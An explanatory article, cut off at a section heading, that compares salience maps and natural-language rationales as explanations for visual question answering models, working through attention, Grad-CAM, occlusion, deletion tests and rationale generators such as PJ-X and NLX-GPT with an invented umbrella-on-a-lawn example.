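# Salience maps, natural-language rationales and feature-name lists as explanations for visual question answering models

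## What a visual question answering model does and what it means to explain an answer

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. A user supplies a photograph and a question, such as "How many bikes are there?" or "Is this a vegetarian pizza?", and a model returns an answer, usually a word or two long. The answer comes without reasons, so researchers have tried to supply them in three common formats: a map of the image regions that mattered, a sentence giving a reason, and a list of named things the model detected. What each format can reveal depends on how the model computes its answer.

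### The task

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set out the open-ended form of the task and introduced the dataset that became the field's standard test, with about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Crowdworkers were asked to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" that could already recognise the objects in the scene, and ten other workers answered each question. A model's answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of those ten workers who gave the same answer, so three matches are enough for full marks.

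Of the answers, 89.32% are a single word, and the same words keep recurring. Agrawal and colleagues therefore had their model choose from the 1,000 most frequent answers instead of composing one. Those 1,000 cover 82.67% of the answers in the training and validation data, so such a model cannot produce roughly one in six of them.

Their experiments showed that much of the model's apparent skill came from the wording of the questions, which matters for any later attempt to explain its answers. A version given only the question scored 50.39%, and adding the image raised the score to just 57.75%, while people score about 83%. A version given only the image scored 28.13%, slightly worse than answering "yes" every time. Bananas are usually yellow, so a model can often answer "What color is the banana?" correctly without the picture. Researchers call this tendency to answer from the wording of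 the question, whatever the image shows, a language prior.

### From image and question to a list of scores

A discriminative VQA model scores a fixed list of possible answers and returns the one with the highest score. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) fully documents one such model, which won that year's VQA Challenge. The challenge used the second version of the VQA dataset, which pairs every question with two images that call for different answers to discourage guessing without using the image.

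The model's image encoder starts with an object detector, a network that draws boxes around likely objects. Earlier models typically divided the image into a regular grid, whose cells cut across objects. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) replaced the grid with the detector's boxes. For each box, the encoder outputs a region feature, a vector of 2,048 numbers that describes how that part of the image looks. An image yields 36 regions in one setting and about 60 on average in another. The detector can also label a box with an attribute and an object, such as "red umbrella", but the VQA model receives only the numbers.

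The question encoder turns each word into a vector of 300 numbers and passes the vectors in order through a recurrent network, which updates its internal state at each word. The final state, which has 512 numbers, is the question vector q.

Attention brings the two together. For each region i, a small learned function takes the region feature vᵢ and the question vector q and outputs a raw score aᵢ. A softmax then converts the raw scores into weights that are positive and sum to one, and the model takes the weighted sum of the region features:

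αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

v̂ = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

After this step, the model uses only the single blended vector v̂, not the separate regions. If regions of grass carry most of the weight, v̂ mostly represents grass.

The model passes q and v̂ each through another layer and multiplies the two outputs element by element to get a joint vector h. The classifier passes h through one more layer and scores each candidate answer by how well the output matches a learned vector for that answer. Teney and colleagues' candidates were the 3,129 correct answers that occur more than eight times in the training data.

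Models differ in how they compute their final scores, which affects how to interpret them. Agrawal and colleagues used a softmax, so their 1,000 scores sum to one and can be treated as the probabilities of competing answers. Teney and colleagues used a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. The scores therefore need not sum to one, and "tan" and "off-white" can both score highly for the same question.

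Neither design can decline to answer. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) point out in *It Takes Two to Tango* that a model of this type must still return an answer from its list when asked for the colour of a woman's shirt in a picture with no woman.

### An invented example: the umbrella on the lawn

Suppose a photograph shows a small red umbrella on a wide green lawn, and the question is "What colour is the umbrella?" A discriminative model with a softmax over 1,000 answers gives "green" a probability of 0.55 and "red" a probability of 0.30, so it answers "green". Ten people looking at the photograph would presumably all write "red", so the model would score zero. Under a softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their raw scores, which here is about 0.6 (the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.30). Raising the raw score of "red" by slightly more than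 that, with the score of "green" unchanged, would change the model's answer to "red".

The mistake fits a documented pattern. In *Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) ran a user study with a model that had 1,000 possible answers. They report that when asked for the colour of a small object such as a soda can, this model may answer with the dominant colour of the scene, even if the object is absent. For example, they show a group of pictures without grass for which the model answered "What color is the grass?" with "blue". "What color is the umbrella?" was one of the seven questions in their study. Each group contains only images for which the model gave the same answer, so the groups make the pattern easy to see but don't show how often it occurs.

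The answer "green" on its own is also consistent with several causes. The attention weights may have favoured the grass, or they may have favoured the umbrella and the classifier then got the colour wrong. The image may also have had very little effect. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) reports that models of the time often settled on an answer after only half of the question, and often kept the same answer when the image changed. A user deciding whether to trust the model on the next photograph would want to know which of these had happened.

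### Models that write their answers

Early models usually treated the task as classification. *Visual Question Answering*, a survey by Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016), lists 29 methods, of which 21 chose from a predefined set of answers and eight generated text. In *Unifying Vision-and-Language Tasks via Text Generation*, Cho, Lei and colleagues (2021) trained a pretrained language model to write the answer, given the question and features from 36 regions of the image. The model performed comparably to the leading task-specific models and did better on questions whose correct answers were rare in training.

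Vision-language models (VLMs) now do this task. They take images and text and generate the answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *LRCP* (2026) and *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) both describe most current VLMs as having the same three parts: a vision encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can take in, and a large language model. In the models covered by the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the projector is a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token. The language model then generates the answer from the visual tokens and the question.

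These tokens differ from the regions of the 2017 model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) contrasts region-based encoders, common in early VQA systems, with patch-based ones. A region-based encoder produces a sparse set of vectors, each representing a presumed object. A patch-based encoder divides the whole image into small squares regardless of content, so one umbrella may span several patches, and a single patch may contain both umbrella and grass.

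*From Image to Language* (2023) gives the two ways of answering as formulas. With v for the image and q for the question, a discriminative model picks one answer from a fixed set A:

â = argmax p(a | v, q), over all a in A

A generative model picks tokens one after another:

âₙ = argmax p(a | v, q, â₁, …, âₙ₋₁), over all tokens a

*DEX-AR* (2026), a method for explaining VLMs, starts from the fact that the image, the prompt and the answer so far all influence each new token. Once a VLM has written "The umbrella is", the next token depends on those three words as well as on the photograph, and anyone explaining the answer has to choose which token to explain. A figure like 0.55 for "green" is now the probability of one token given the text before it, rather than a score among 1,000 possible answers.

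A model that generates its answer as text can also generate a reason for it. The Qwen Team trained its models partly on long chains of thought (passages of reasoning in text) and released "thinking" variants alongside the ordinary ones.

### Three formats

A salience map is an overlay on the image that marks how much each region mattered, by some stated measure. If the measure is the weights with which the model combines image regions (the α values above), the map is an attention map. A rationale is a natural-language sentence or passage offered as the reason for an answer. A feature-name list names the objects, scenes, attributes or internal features that the system detected or supposedly used. For the umbrella, a map might be brightest over the lawn, a rationale might read "because it matches the grass", and a list might contain "grass", "umbrella" and "outdoors".

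*Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) looks back on the Explainable Question Answering System project (EQUAS), which DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded for three and a half years within a wider programme on explainable AI. The project began with salience maps, English sentences and lists of feature names as explanations for discriminative systems, especially VQA models. After fixed explanations proved only mildly helpful, the team moved on to ones that users can edit.

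### What an explanation is supposed to get right

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what actually caused the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The difference is hardest to notice when the model is right. Suppose the umbrella were green instead of red, and the model again answered "green" because green dominates the scene. The rationale "because the canopy is green" would be true of the picture, and most people would accept it, but it would be unfaithful because the canopy had little to do with the answer. "Because most of the picture is green" would be faithful, but most people would consider it a bad reason.

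Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. Asking people to rate an explanation measures its plausibility. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed in 2018 that researchers usually evaluated explanations this way, by whether judges found them good or trusted the model more. Testing faithfulness requires changing the model or its input, for example by recolouring the lawn brown, leaving the umbrella alone, and seeing whether the answer changes.

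Explanations also differ in scope. Ferguson and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns how the model handled one case, and global if it describes how the model works in general. A salience map over the umbrella photograph is local. A global explanation would be a rule such as that the model tends to name the dominant colour when the object is small, which a user might have to see many maps to suspect. Most of the work in EQUAS was on local explanations, but the team also wrote a global explanation by hand for one VQA model. One of its rules was that the system will almost always be wrong when the answer requires reading letters or numbers.

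Explanations also differ in where they come from. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran et al.) separates introspective explanations, which draw on the internal states of the decision process, from justifications, which a system generates to be consistent with the model's output. An attention map is introspective because it displays weights that the model computes on the way to its answer. A justification might come from a second network that receives the photograph, the question and the answer "green" and writes a sentence that fits them. That network could write a fluent sentence for "green" regardless of how the first model reached that answer.

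A read-out of internal states can be unfaithful, because it may display something that played no part in the answer. For example, the object detector in the 2017 model might well label the box around the umbrella "red umbrella". That label is an internal output of the system, but the part that answered "green" never received it. A justification can be faithful as well as plausible if it happens to name the real cause.

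## Salience maps: how they are computed and what they measure

A salience map can show attention weights, the gradient of the answer's score, or the effect on the answer of covering part of the image. These are different quantities, so two maps for the same image, question and answer can highlight different regions without either being wrong.

### Attention weights

The simplest map displays the attention weights αᵢ. Take the umbrella photograph again, with a person and some sky in it, and suppose that the attention function gives the umbrella, lawn, person and sky raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. Dividing each by the total gives the softmax weights:

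α = (0.61, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08)

The map is brightest over the umbrella, but its weights measure only how large a share of the blended vector v̂ comes from each region. They don't show what each region's vector contains or what the later layers do with it. The model computes the weights before it scores any answer, so the same map accompanies "green" at 0.55 and "red" at 0.30. The weights therefore don't support the conclusion a user will probably draw from the map, that the model found the right object and misjudged its colour.

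Developers do not normally train attention weights to be informative. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) describe attention as an intermediate variable that the model adjusts to answer better, and call it "simply fortuitous" that some of the resulting maps make sense to people.

Models that take their regions from an object detector produce object-level attention maps, with one weight per box instead of one per grid cell. The map's crisp edges come from the detector, which draws its boxes before the question is used, though they can make it look as though the model had singled out an object. Boxes also overlap. A box around the lawn would enclose the umbrella, so the lawn's vector may hold some information about red fabric, and whoever draws the map must choose how to colour the pixels in both boxes.

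### Gradients and Grad-CAM

A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when an input changes slightly. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2016) treats a VQA model as a function of the image and the question. It approximates that function by a straight line near one test case and uses the slope for each pixel as that pixel's importance.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) applies gradients at the last convolutional layer of the image encoder. The layer's output is a stack of grids, called channels, and each channel has high values where a particular visual pattern appears. The method gives each channel one weight, the average slope of the answer's score with respect to that channel, and then adds up the weighted channels:

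wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

Here y is the raw score of the answer being explained, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of channel k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map keeps only the positions that raise the score.

Suppose one channel responds to green texture, with a value of 3 on the lawn and 0 on the umbrella, and another responds to red fabric, with 0 on the lawn and 2 on the umbrella. If their averaged slopes for the answer "green" are 0.5 and −0.4, the lawn gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the umbrella gets −0.4 × 2 = −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0. If the slopes for "red" are −0.3 and 0.6, the lawn gets 0 after ReLU and the umbrella gets 1.2. A Grad-CAM map is therefore specific to one answer, unlike the attention map. It also doesn't require an attention step, and *Grad-CAM* reports maps for VQA models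 that have none.

The map is coarse because the last convolutional layer has few positions. Averaging also gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, even if the green-texture channel affects the answer differently on the lawn and in a tree. A slope measures only the effect of tiny changes, so if the score for "green" has levelled off, its slope with respect to the lawn can be close to zero even though removing the whole lawn would change the answer.

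### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces the tiny change with a large one. The experimenter covers a region r, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the original answer a has fallen:

importance(r) = p(a | v, q) − p(a | v without r, q)

Goyal and colleagues divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid and covered one cell at a time with a grey patch, which takes 256 extra runs of the model. They also dropped one word at a time from the question. The method needs only the model's output probabilities, not access to its internals.

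Suppose covering the umbrella lowers the model's score for "green" from 0.55 to 0.50, and covering the lawn lowers it to 0.20. The umbrella's importance is 0.05 and the lawn's is 0.35. This map is brightest over the lawn, whereas the attention map was brightest over the umbrella.

A simplified model shows how both maps can be right. In this model, the raw score of "green" is a sum with one term per region, each term is the attention weight multiplied by how strongly that region's vector favours "green", and covering a region removes only its term. Under a softmax, the fall from 0.55 to 0.50 when the umbrella is covered corresponds to a loss of 0.20 in the raw score, and the fall from 0.55 to 0.20 when the lawn is covered corresponds to a loss of 1.59. Dividing these losses by the attention weights gives about 0.33 for the umbrella and about 7 for the lawn, so the lawn's vector favours "green"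 about twenty times as strongly per unit of weight. The attention map shows only the weights, while occlusion measures the effect of the whole product. In a real model, covering a region would also shift the attention weights, and the later layers don't simply add the terms.

The attention map shows where the blended vector came from, while the occlusion map shows which region this answer depended on with the rest of the picture left in place. A user who wants to know what caused the mistake needs the occlusion map. In the simplified model, covering the lawn raises "red" to 0.53 and corrects the answer.

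Occlusion can also miss redundant evidence. Suppose a path splits the lawn in two and either half is enough to produce "green". Covering one half at a time barely lowers the probability of that answer, so the lawn stays dark on the map even though the answer depended on it. The grey patch also adds something to the photograph as well as hiding part of it, and the model may react to the patch.

### Maps for transformers

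A vision-language model has no single set of attention weights. Its language model is a transformer, a network of many layers in which each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights from every token to the tokens before it. In Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), *See What You Are Told*, the weight from token i to token j is

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( queryᵢ · keyⱼ / √d )

where the query and the key are learned transformations of the two tokens and d is their length. There is one possible map for every head, layer and generated word, so anyone who presents "the" attention map of a VLM has already averaged or selected.

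Information also mixes between tokens as they pass through the layers. By the middle of the network, the token for the word "umbrella" in the question may hold information from patches of grass. If the model then uses that token to produce its answer, a map of direct attention to the image doesn't show the grass's contribution.

Relevance propagation tries to follow such indirect routes. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, describes a version that Chefer and colleagues published in 2021. It keeps a table R whose entry R(t, j) records how relevant token j is to token t. At the start each token is relevant only to itself. Each layer then updates the table:

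E = average over heads of ReLU(G ⊙ A)

R ← R + E R

A is a head's table of attention weights, G is the gradient of the output score with respect to those weights, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. A connection therefore counts only if it has attention weight and increasing that weight would raise the score. The product E R passes relevance along, so if the answer draws on the word "umbrella" and that word has drawn on the grass, the grass receives some credit. An older method, attention rollout, multiplies the attention tables of successive layers without using gradients.

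Shen adapted the procedure to whole responses. The adapted method gives more weight to deeper layers and to heads whose attention coincides with positive gradients. It computes a map for each generated word, then combines the maps according to the model's confidence in each word and the word's relevance to the prompt. This requires one backward pass per generated token.

### Comparing maps with human attention

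The oldest of the common tests compares a map with the regions that people use. Das and colleagues showed crowdworkers blurred photographs with questions, and the workers sharpened parts of each photograph by rubbing them with the mouse. In the version that worked best, the workers also saw the correct answer and tried to sharpen only what someone else would need to answer the question. A second group answered from the partly sharpened photographs with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the originals. The resulting dataset, VQA-HAT (for "human attention"), covers 58,475 training and 1,374 validation question-image pairs. It does not record eye movements, and *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) notes that workers who sharpen irrelevant regions add noise.

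To compare two maps, Das and colleagues shrank both to 14 × 14 cells, ranked the cells by brightness and correlated the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Attention maps from two leading VQA models of the time scored between 0.25 and 0.26 against people's maps. Maps from different people scored 0.62 against one another. A program that predicts where people look in a picture when they have no question to answer scored 0.50.

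Much of that last figure comes from overlap in the middle of the picture, where photographers put their subjects and many questions are aimed. A map that is simply bright in the centre scored 0.46. When the researchers dropped every human map that correlated positively with this central map, the eye-movement predictor's score fell to −0.06, below the best VQA attention map's 0.11. The models' attention therefore carried some information specific to the question, but not much.

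Such scores measure agreement with people, which is a form of plausibility, and a map can score well without being a good explanation. A person asked for the umbrella's colour would sharpen the umbrella. The attention map, with 0.61 on the umbrella, agrees with that person and the occlusion map doesn't, but the occlusion map is the one that identifies the cause of "green". The scores therefore favour the less useful map when the model has gone wrong for a reason no person would share.

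Goyal and colleagues found a similar ordering in real data. They measured how well maps from a discriminative model without an attention step agreed with human maps. Their occlusion maps, which directly measure an effect on the answer, scored 0.17. Maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that produces sharper pictures by discarding negative gradients at each ReLU on the way back to the image, scored 0.29.

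Correct answers can also rest on cues that people ignore. In one of Shen's examples, a VLM was asked what type of court a picture shows and correctly answered that it was a clay court. People sharpened the player, while the model's map was brightest over the orange surface and the lines. In another, the model correctly said which way some rowers were going. People marked the body of the boat, while the map was brightest over the oars and the splash. Both maps scored negatively against the human ones. Shen concludes that a mismatch doesn't make the model's evidence invalid, which seems right, since clay is a better clue to a clay court than a tennis player is. But the examples can't establish that the model used the clay, because the only evidence for that is the map itself.

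Scores of this kind depend on the mapping method as well as the model. An earlier study reported a correlation of −0.20 between a VLM's maps and VQA-HAT and inferred that such models focus on different regions from people. For another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, Shen's maps scored +0.25 and raw attention scored 0.02. Removing the extra weight on deeper layers lowered the score of Shen's maps from +0.25 to −0.17. Training a model to match human maps also raises agreement, but it doesn't show that the model's answers depend on the marked regions.

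### Randomising the model's weights

A map that explains a model should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests for this and illustrates the idea with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient of f is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. For a real network, the test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. A second test compares the maps from a model trained on the true labels with those from a model trained on shuffled labels.

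*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and a sharpened variant of Grad-CAM that incorporates it, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data. A map that mostly traces edges would behave this way. It would outline the umbrella whether the network had learned to answer questions or had random weights, and people would find it convincing in both cases. This casts doubt on guided backpropagation's score of 0.29 against human attention, since a map may be able to reach that score just by tracing prominent objects.

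*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task and the data. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label, so a good map had to mark that object and ignore the rest. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed on these tasks. When a picture contains a single large object, maps of a trained and an untrained network may look alike because there is nothing else to mark. Both papers studied image classifiers, and passing shows only that a map changes with the model's parameters. Attention weights would change too, but that doesn't show that the answer depends on the brightest region.

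### Deleting the marked regions

A deletion test checks whether the model's answer depends on the regions that a map ranks highest. The experimenter removes those regions, asks the question again and measures how much the answer changes. Shen removed patches in order of salience and tracked the probability of the model's original answer, scaled so that a lower score means the probability fell faster. With up to 30% of the patches removed, Shen's maps scored 0.617, raw attention 0.723 and Grad-CAM 0.782. The human maps from VQA-HAT scored best, at 0.589. On average, the regions that people consider useful did matter to this model, so a map's agreement with human maps is some evidence that the answer depends on the regions it highlights. But an average result is little help in judging the map for a single surprising mistake, which is when a user most needs an explanation.

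*AnswerMap* (2026) introduced a new kind of map and ran a stricter comparison. The method cuts an image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows each band to the VLM on its own, and asks whether it contains the thing in question. A cell's importance is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. This takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid. The method tests whether a region is sufficient when shown alone, while occlusion tests whether it is necessary given everything else, so redundancy in the image does less harm to the new map. However, when two objects match, the multiplication also gives high importance to the two empty cells where their rows and columns cross.

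The comparison had two parts. In the agreement test, the model received a description of an object and pointed to it by generating coordinates, and the score is the probability that a map ranks the cell at that point above a random cell (0.5 is chance). In the deletion test, the researchers greyed out the eight highest of 64 cells and counted how often a correct answer changed. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model:

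| Map | Agreement with the model's own pointing | Answers changed, questions about text in images | Answers changed, questions about objects and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band questions (8 × 8) | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevance propagation | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, selected layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.46 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
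| Attention rollout | 0.46 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Raw attention did worse than chance at finding the place the model pointed to. On questions about objects and relations, deleting the cells with the most attention changed fewer answers than deleting random cells. Blurring the cells instead of greying them gave almost the same figures on the text questions, so the colour of the patch doesn't explain the pattern.

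The result for attention varies between models, though. On the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model, attention scored 0.63 for agreement, the highest of the competing methods. On the 4-billion version, a search over 200 examples selected a layer for attention that did worse than the last layer, so attention could have scored higher than 0.38 there.

The new method's lead over occlusion is also narrower than it appears in the table. In the deletion test on three other models, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other, and the new method's main remaining advantage is that it needs less compute. Both methods need only output probabilities, so they can be used on closed models such as GPT-6-sol, whose attention and gradients nobody outside OpenAI can inspect. *AnswerMap* includes maps of GPT-6-sol made through its public interface.

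The deletion test used questions that the model had answered correctly, so it doesn't cover mistakes like the umbrella. In a separate experiment that partly fills this gap, the same model was asked whether particular objects were present and wrongly said yes 223 times. Deleting the cells marked by the band map reversed 69.5% of those answers, compared with 11.2% for random cells. Errors of this kind can therefore depend on a particular part of the image, which a salience map can locate.

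### Attention sinks

Raw attention performs poorly partly because some image tokens receive a lot of weight whatever the question. Kang and colleagues call these tokens visual attention sinks. They found that in LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, the same few patches received high attention for the word "knife" as for the word "cup", and that these patches were mostly in the background.

Inside the network, each token is a list of several thousand numbers, and in sink tokens a few specific entries are very large. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are entries 1415 and 2533. The same entries are very large in the marker that opens a text, which was already known to attract a lot of attention in language models. The VLM thus seems to inherit image sinks from the language model inside it. A softmax has to distribute a total weight of one even if nothing in the image is relevant to the current word, but Kang and colleagues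 leave open how training turns particular patches into sinks.

They then blocked the text from drawing on the sink tokens, and performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a large drop. Sink tokens matter little because, as in the simplified umbrella model, a token adds its attention weight multiplied by a transformed version of its contents, and for sinks this product is small despite the large weight. On the umbrella photograph, a corner of sky could be the brightest spot on the attention map and barely influence "green".

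Concentrated attention isn't always harmless in this way. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies VLMs as judges that compare the outputs of computer-vision methods. In three Gemma-4 models, between 10% and 13% of the image tokens received 86% to 91% of the attention. These tokens lacked the signature of enormous entries, and blocking them did change the models' answers. A bright patch that appears under every question may therefore be inert or important, and an intervention is needed to tell which.

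### What better maps achieve

Some attention maps do highlight the evidence. Before turning to judging, Vu and colleagues checked their three models on ordinary visual question answering. They used 100 questions to select the layers whose attention best located the relevant part of the image, then tested those layers on 800 others for which people had marked the region containing the evidence. The maps separated that region from the rest of the image with a score of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. This is much higher than the 0.38 in the table above, but the models, the choice of layers and the target all differ. A region marked by people also isn't necessarily the one the model needed.

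Attention also depended on the question. Vu and colleagues compared the most-attended quarter of each image under two questions, measuring overlap as the area the two quarters share divided by the area they cover together. The overlap was 76% to 78% when the second question was a rewording of the first, but only 27% to 29% when it was a different question. Two randomly chosen quarters would overlap by about 14%. In a supporting experiment, the researchers prevented the question's tokens from drawing information from the image, which lowered the probability of the answer by 25% to 35%. Doing the same to random text tokens lowered it by 3% to 6%.

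Moving attention away from the sinks can even improve the model. Kang and colleagues selected the heads that put most of their image attention on tokens other than the sinks and, in those heads, moved 60% of the sinks' weight to the rest of the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a test of questions about objects and relations, and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users. Moving the weight in every head left the model unable to produce answers. Attention in particular heads therefore affects the output, which is a reason to select heads before drawing a map rather than average over all of them.

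Even the best of these maps only partly explains the model's answers. When *AnswerMap* deleted the highest-scoring eighth of the image, 47% of the model's correct answers to questions about text stayed correct, as did 78% of those about objects and relations. Giving the model a close-up of the marked region corrected half of its 42 wrong answers on one test, but a close-up of a random region corrected 38% of them.

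### What a faithful map leaves out

Suppose the occlusion map of the umbrella photograph is entirely faithful, so the answer "green" did depend on the lawn. The model might have mistaken a patch of grass for the umbrella, found the umbrella but blended its colour with the surroundings, or recognised a park and given the most common colour for parks without registering an umbrella. All three would produce the same bright lawn on the map, but they lead to different expectations about other photographs. On a beach, a model that answers from the type of scene might say "yellow" even if the umbrella filled the frame, while one that blends colours would probably get a large umbrella right.

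A salience map highlights regions of an image but doesn't show what the model recognised in them. Shen gives the example of a VLM that was asked which sex uses a restroom. The correct answer was male, but the model answered that it was for both. The map was brighter over the sinks than over the urinals, and Shen attributes the error to this focus. But the model's stated reason was that the room "includes urinals and sinks". It had evidently recognised the urinals, so the error was in the inference it drew from them, which a salience map cannot show.

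Visual puzzles make it easier to distinguish finding the relevant region from reasoning about it. In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks such as mentally rotating a shape or predicting how a folded sheet will look. People averaged about 80%, while the best model scored below 50%. Their attention analysis showed that models could locate the relevant answer region and still fail to reason reliably about it, so a salience map for a wrong answer can look the same as one for a correct answer.

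Some questions aren't about any particular part of the image. When Vu and colleagues changed the criterion a judge used to compare pictures, for example from shape to sharpness, 16% to 21% of its answers changed, but the most-attended regions still overlapped by 67% to 71%. Such criteria apply to the whole picture, so the judge has to examine the same areas for each one.

The colours of a salience map can also hide how much the image mattered overall. Software usually scales them so that the highest value is red. If the model had relied on a language prior and covering the lawn had lowered the score for "green" by only 0.01, the scaled map could look the same as one where the score fell by 0.35. Attention weights have this problem even without colour scaling, because they add up to one even when the image has no effect on the answer.

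## Natural-language rationales: how they are written and whether they give the real reason

A written rationale can describe how the model interpreted the region it relied on, which a salience map does not show. For example, "because it matches the grass" identifies a specific mistake, which a map highlighting the lawn cannot do. But a rationale is informative only if the process that wrote it drew on the computation behind the answer. Most systems that write rationales learned by imitating people who were explaining why an answer was correct, without knowing how a model had reached it.

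### Learning from human reasons

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-X, a dataset of human-written reasons for answers in the VQA dataset. VQA-X has 41,817 reasons for 32,886 question-answer pairs on 28,180 images. The reasons average under nine words, with one for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair. For some images, annotators also outlined the regions that best justify the answer.

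VQA-X leaves out many simple questions. Park and colleagues wanted to avoid questions like "What is the color of the banana?", because people struggle to give a reason for a colour. They favoured questions that earlier annotators had judged too hard for children under nine, and also drew on the second VQA dataset's pairs of similar images with different answers. Training on VQA-X would therefore give a generator few examples, if any, of reasons for an answer like "green" to "What colour is the umbrella?"

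A text generator learns from these reasons by maximum likelihood. Given the image v, the question q, the answer a and the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts its parameters to minimise

L = − Σₜ log p(rₜ | v, q, a, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the words that a person wrote. Suppose the umbrella really is green and the human reason is "because the canopy is green". If the generator gives the last word a probability of 0.8, that word adds 0.22 to the loss. If it gives the word a probability of 0.1, the word adds 2.30.

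This formula has no term for the cause of the model's answer, and minimising it trains the generator to write what a person would write. If the model answered "green" because of the lawn, a generator that favoured "because most of the picture is green" would be more faithful but have a higher loss, since the person wrote about the canopy. People and models sometimes rely on the same evidence, in which case the rationale is faithful by coincidence. The reasons in VQA-X also all support correct answers, so the training data contains no examples of how to explain a mistake.

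### Answering first, then writing a reason

Park and colleagues built their Pointing and Justification model, PJ-X, from two parts. The answering model divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid, combines the grid's features with the question, computes attention weights and picks one of 3,000 answers. The explanation model then takes over:

1. It turns the answer into a vector and combines it with the features of the image and the question.
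2. It computes a second attention map from the result.
3. It uses this map to take a new weighted sum of the image features, and adds the question and the answer again.
4. A recurrent network writes the reason one word at a time.

The second map, which shows the weights the model used to write the sentence, agrees better with people than the first map, which shows the weights it used to answer. The rank correlation with the regions that VQA-X annotators had outlined was 0.34 for the second map and 0.22 for the first. Park and colleagues count this as an improvement in pointing to evidence, but it is an improvement in plausibility, because the second map played no part in choosing the answer.

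The generator receives the answer as an input, so it can justify a wrong one. In an example from Park and colleagues, on the related task of naming the activity in a picture, the model wrongly answered "vacuuming". The explanation's map marked an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner, and the text fitted the answer. Park and colleagues present such cases as evidence that the two parts of the system are consistent, but any generator that receives the answer would behave like this.

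### Writing the answer and the reason as one string

Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, argued that a separate generator disconnects the explanation from the reasoning behind the answer. In their model, a single small language model writes both. It takes the question and features from an image encoder, and produces one string of the form "the answer is … because …". They first trained the language model to caption images, then tuned it on VQA-X to maximize the likelihood of the answer and the reason together.

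NLX-GPT is smaller, faster and more accurate than e-UG, the strongest two-part model at the time. It has 182 million parameters, compared with e-UG's 277 million, and takes about 55 milliseconds per question, compared with about 929. It answered 83.1% of the VQA-X test questions correctly, while e-UG answered 80.5%. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) used both PJ-X and NLX-GPT in a study that tested, using greyscale images, how well users understood such models.

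Sammani and colleagues call their model faithful because the same network produces the answer and the reason. Sharing a network makes it possible for both to draw on the same information, but doesn't ensure that they do. The model generates text from left to right, so the probability of the whole string splits into two factors:

p(a, r | v, q) = p(a | v, q) × p(r | v, q, a)

When a model writes its answer before its rationale, the probability of the answer doesn't depend on the rationale. If the model writes "green because", the words after "because" can't have influenced the choice of "green". The rationale might still describe the cause correctly, but only if the network has learned to report it, and the training objective is still to imitate human reasons.

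Sammani and colleagues also point out that NLX-GPT can explain another model's answers. The user appends the other model's answer to the question, and NLX-GPT continues with a reason. This explanation would look the same as one for NLX-GPT's own answer, even though NLX-GPT has no access to the model that chose the answer. A fluent explanation is therefore no evidence of a link to the answer's cause.

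### Retrieving descriptions that match the attention map

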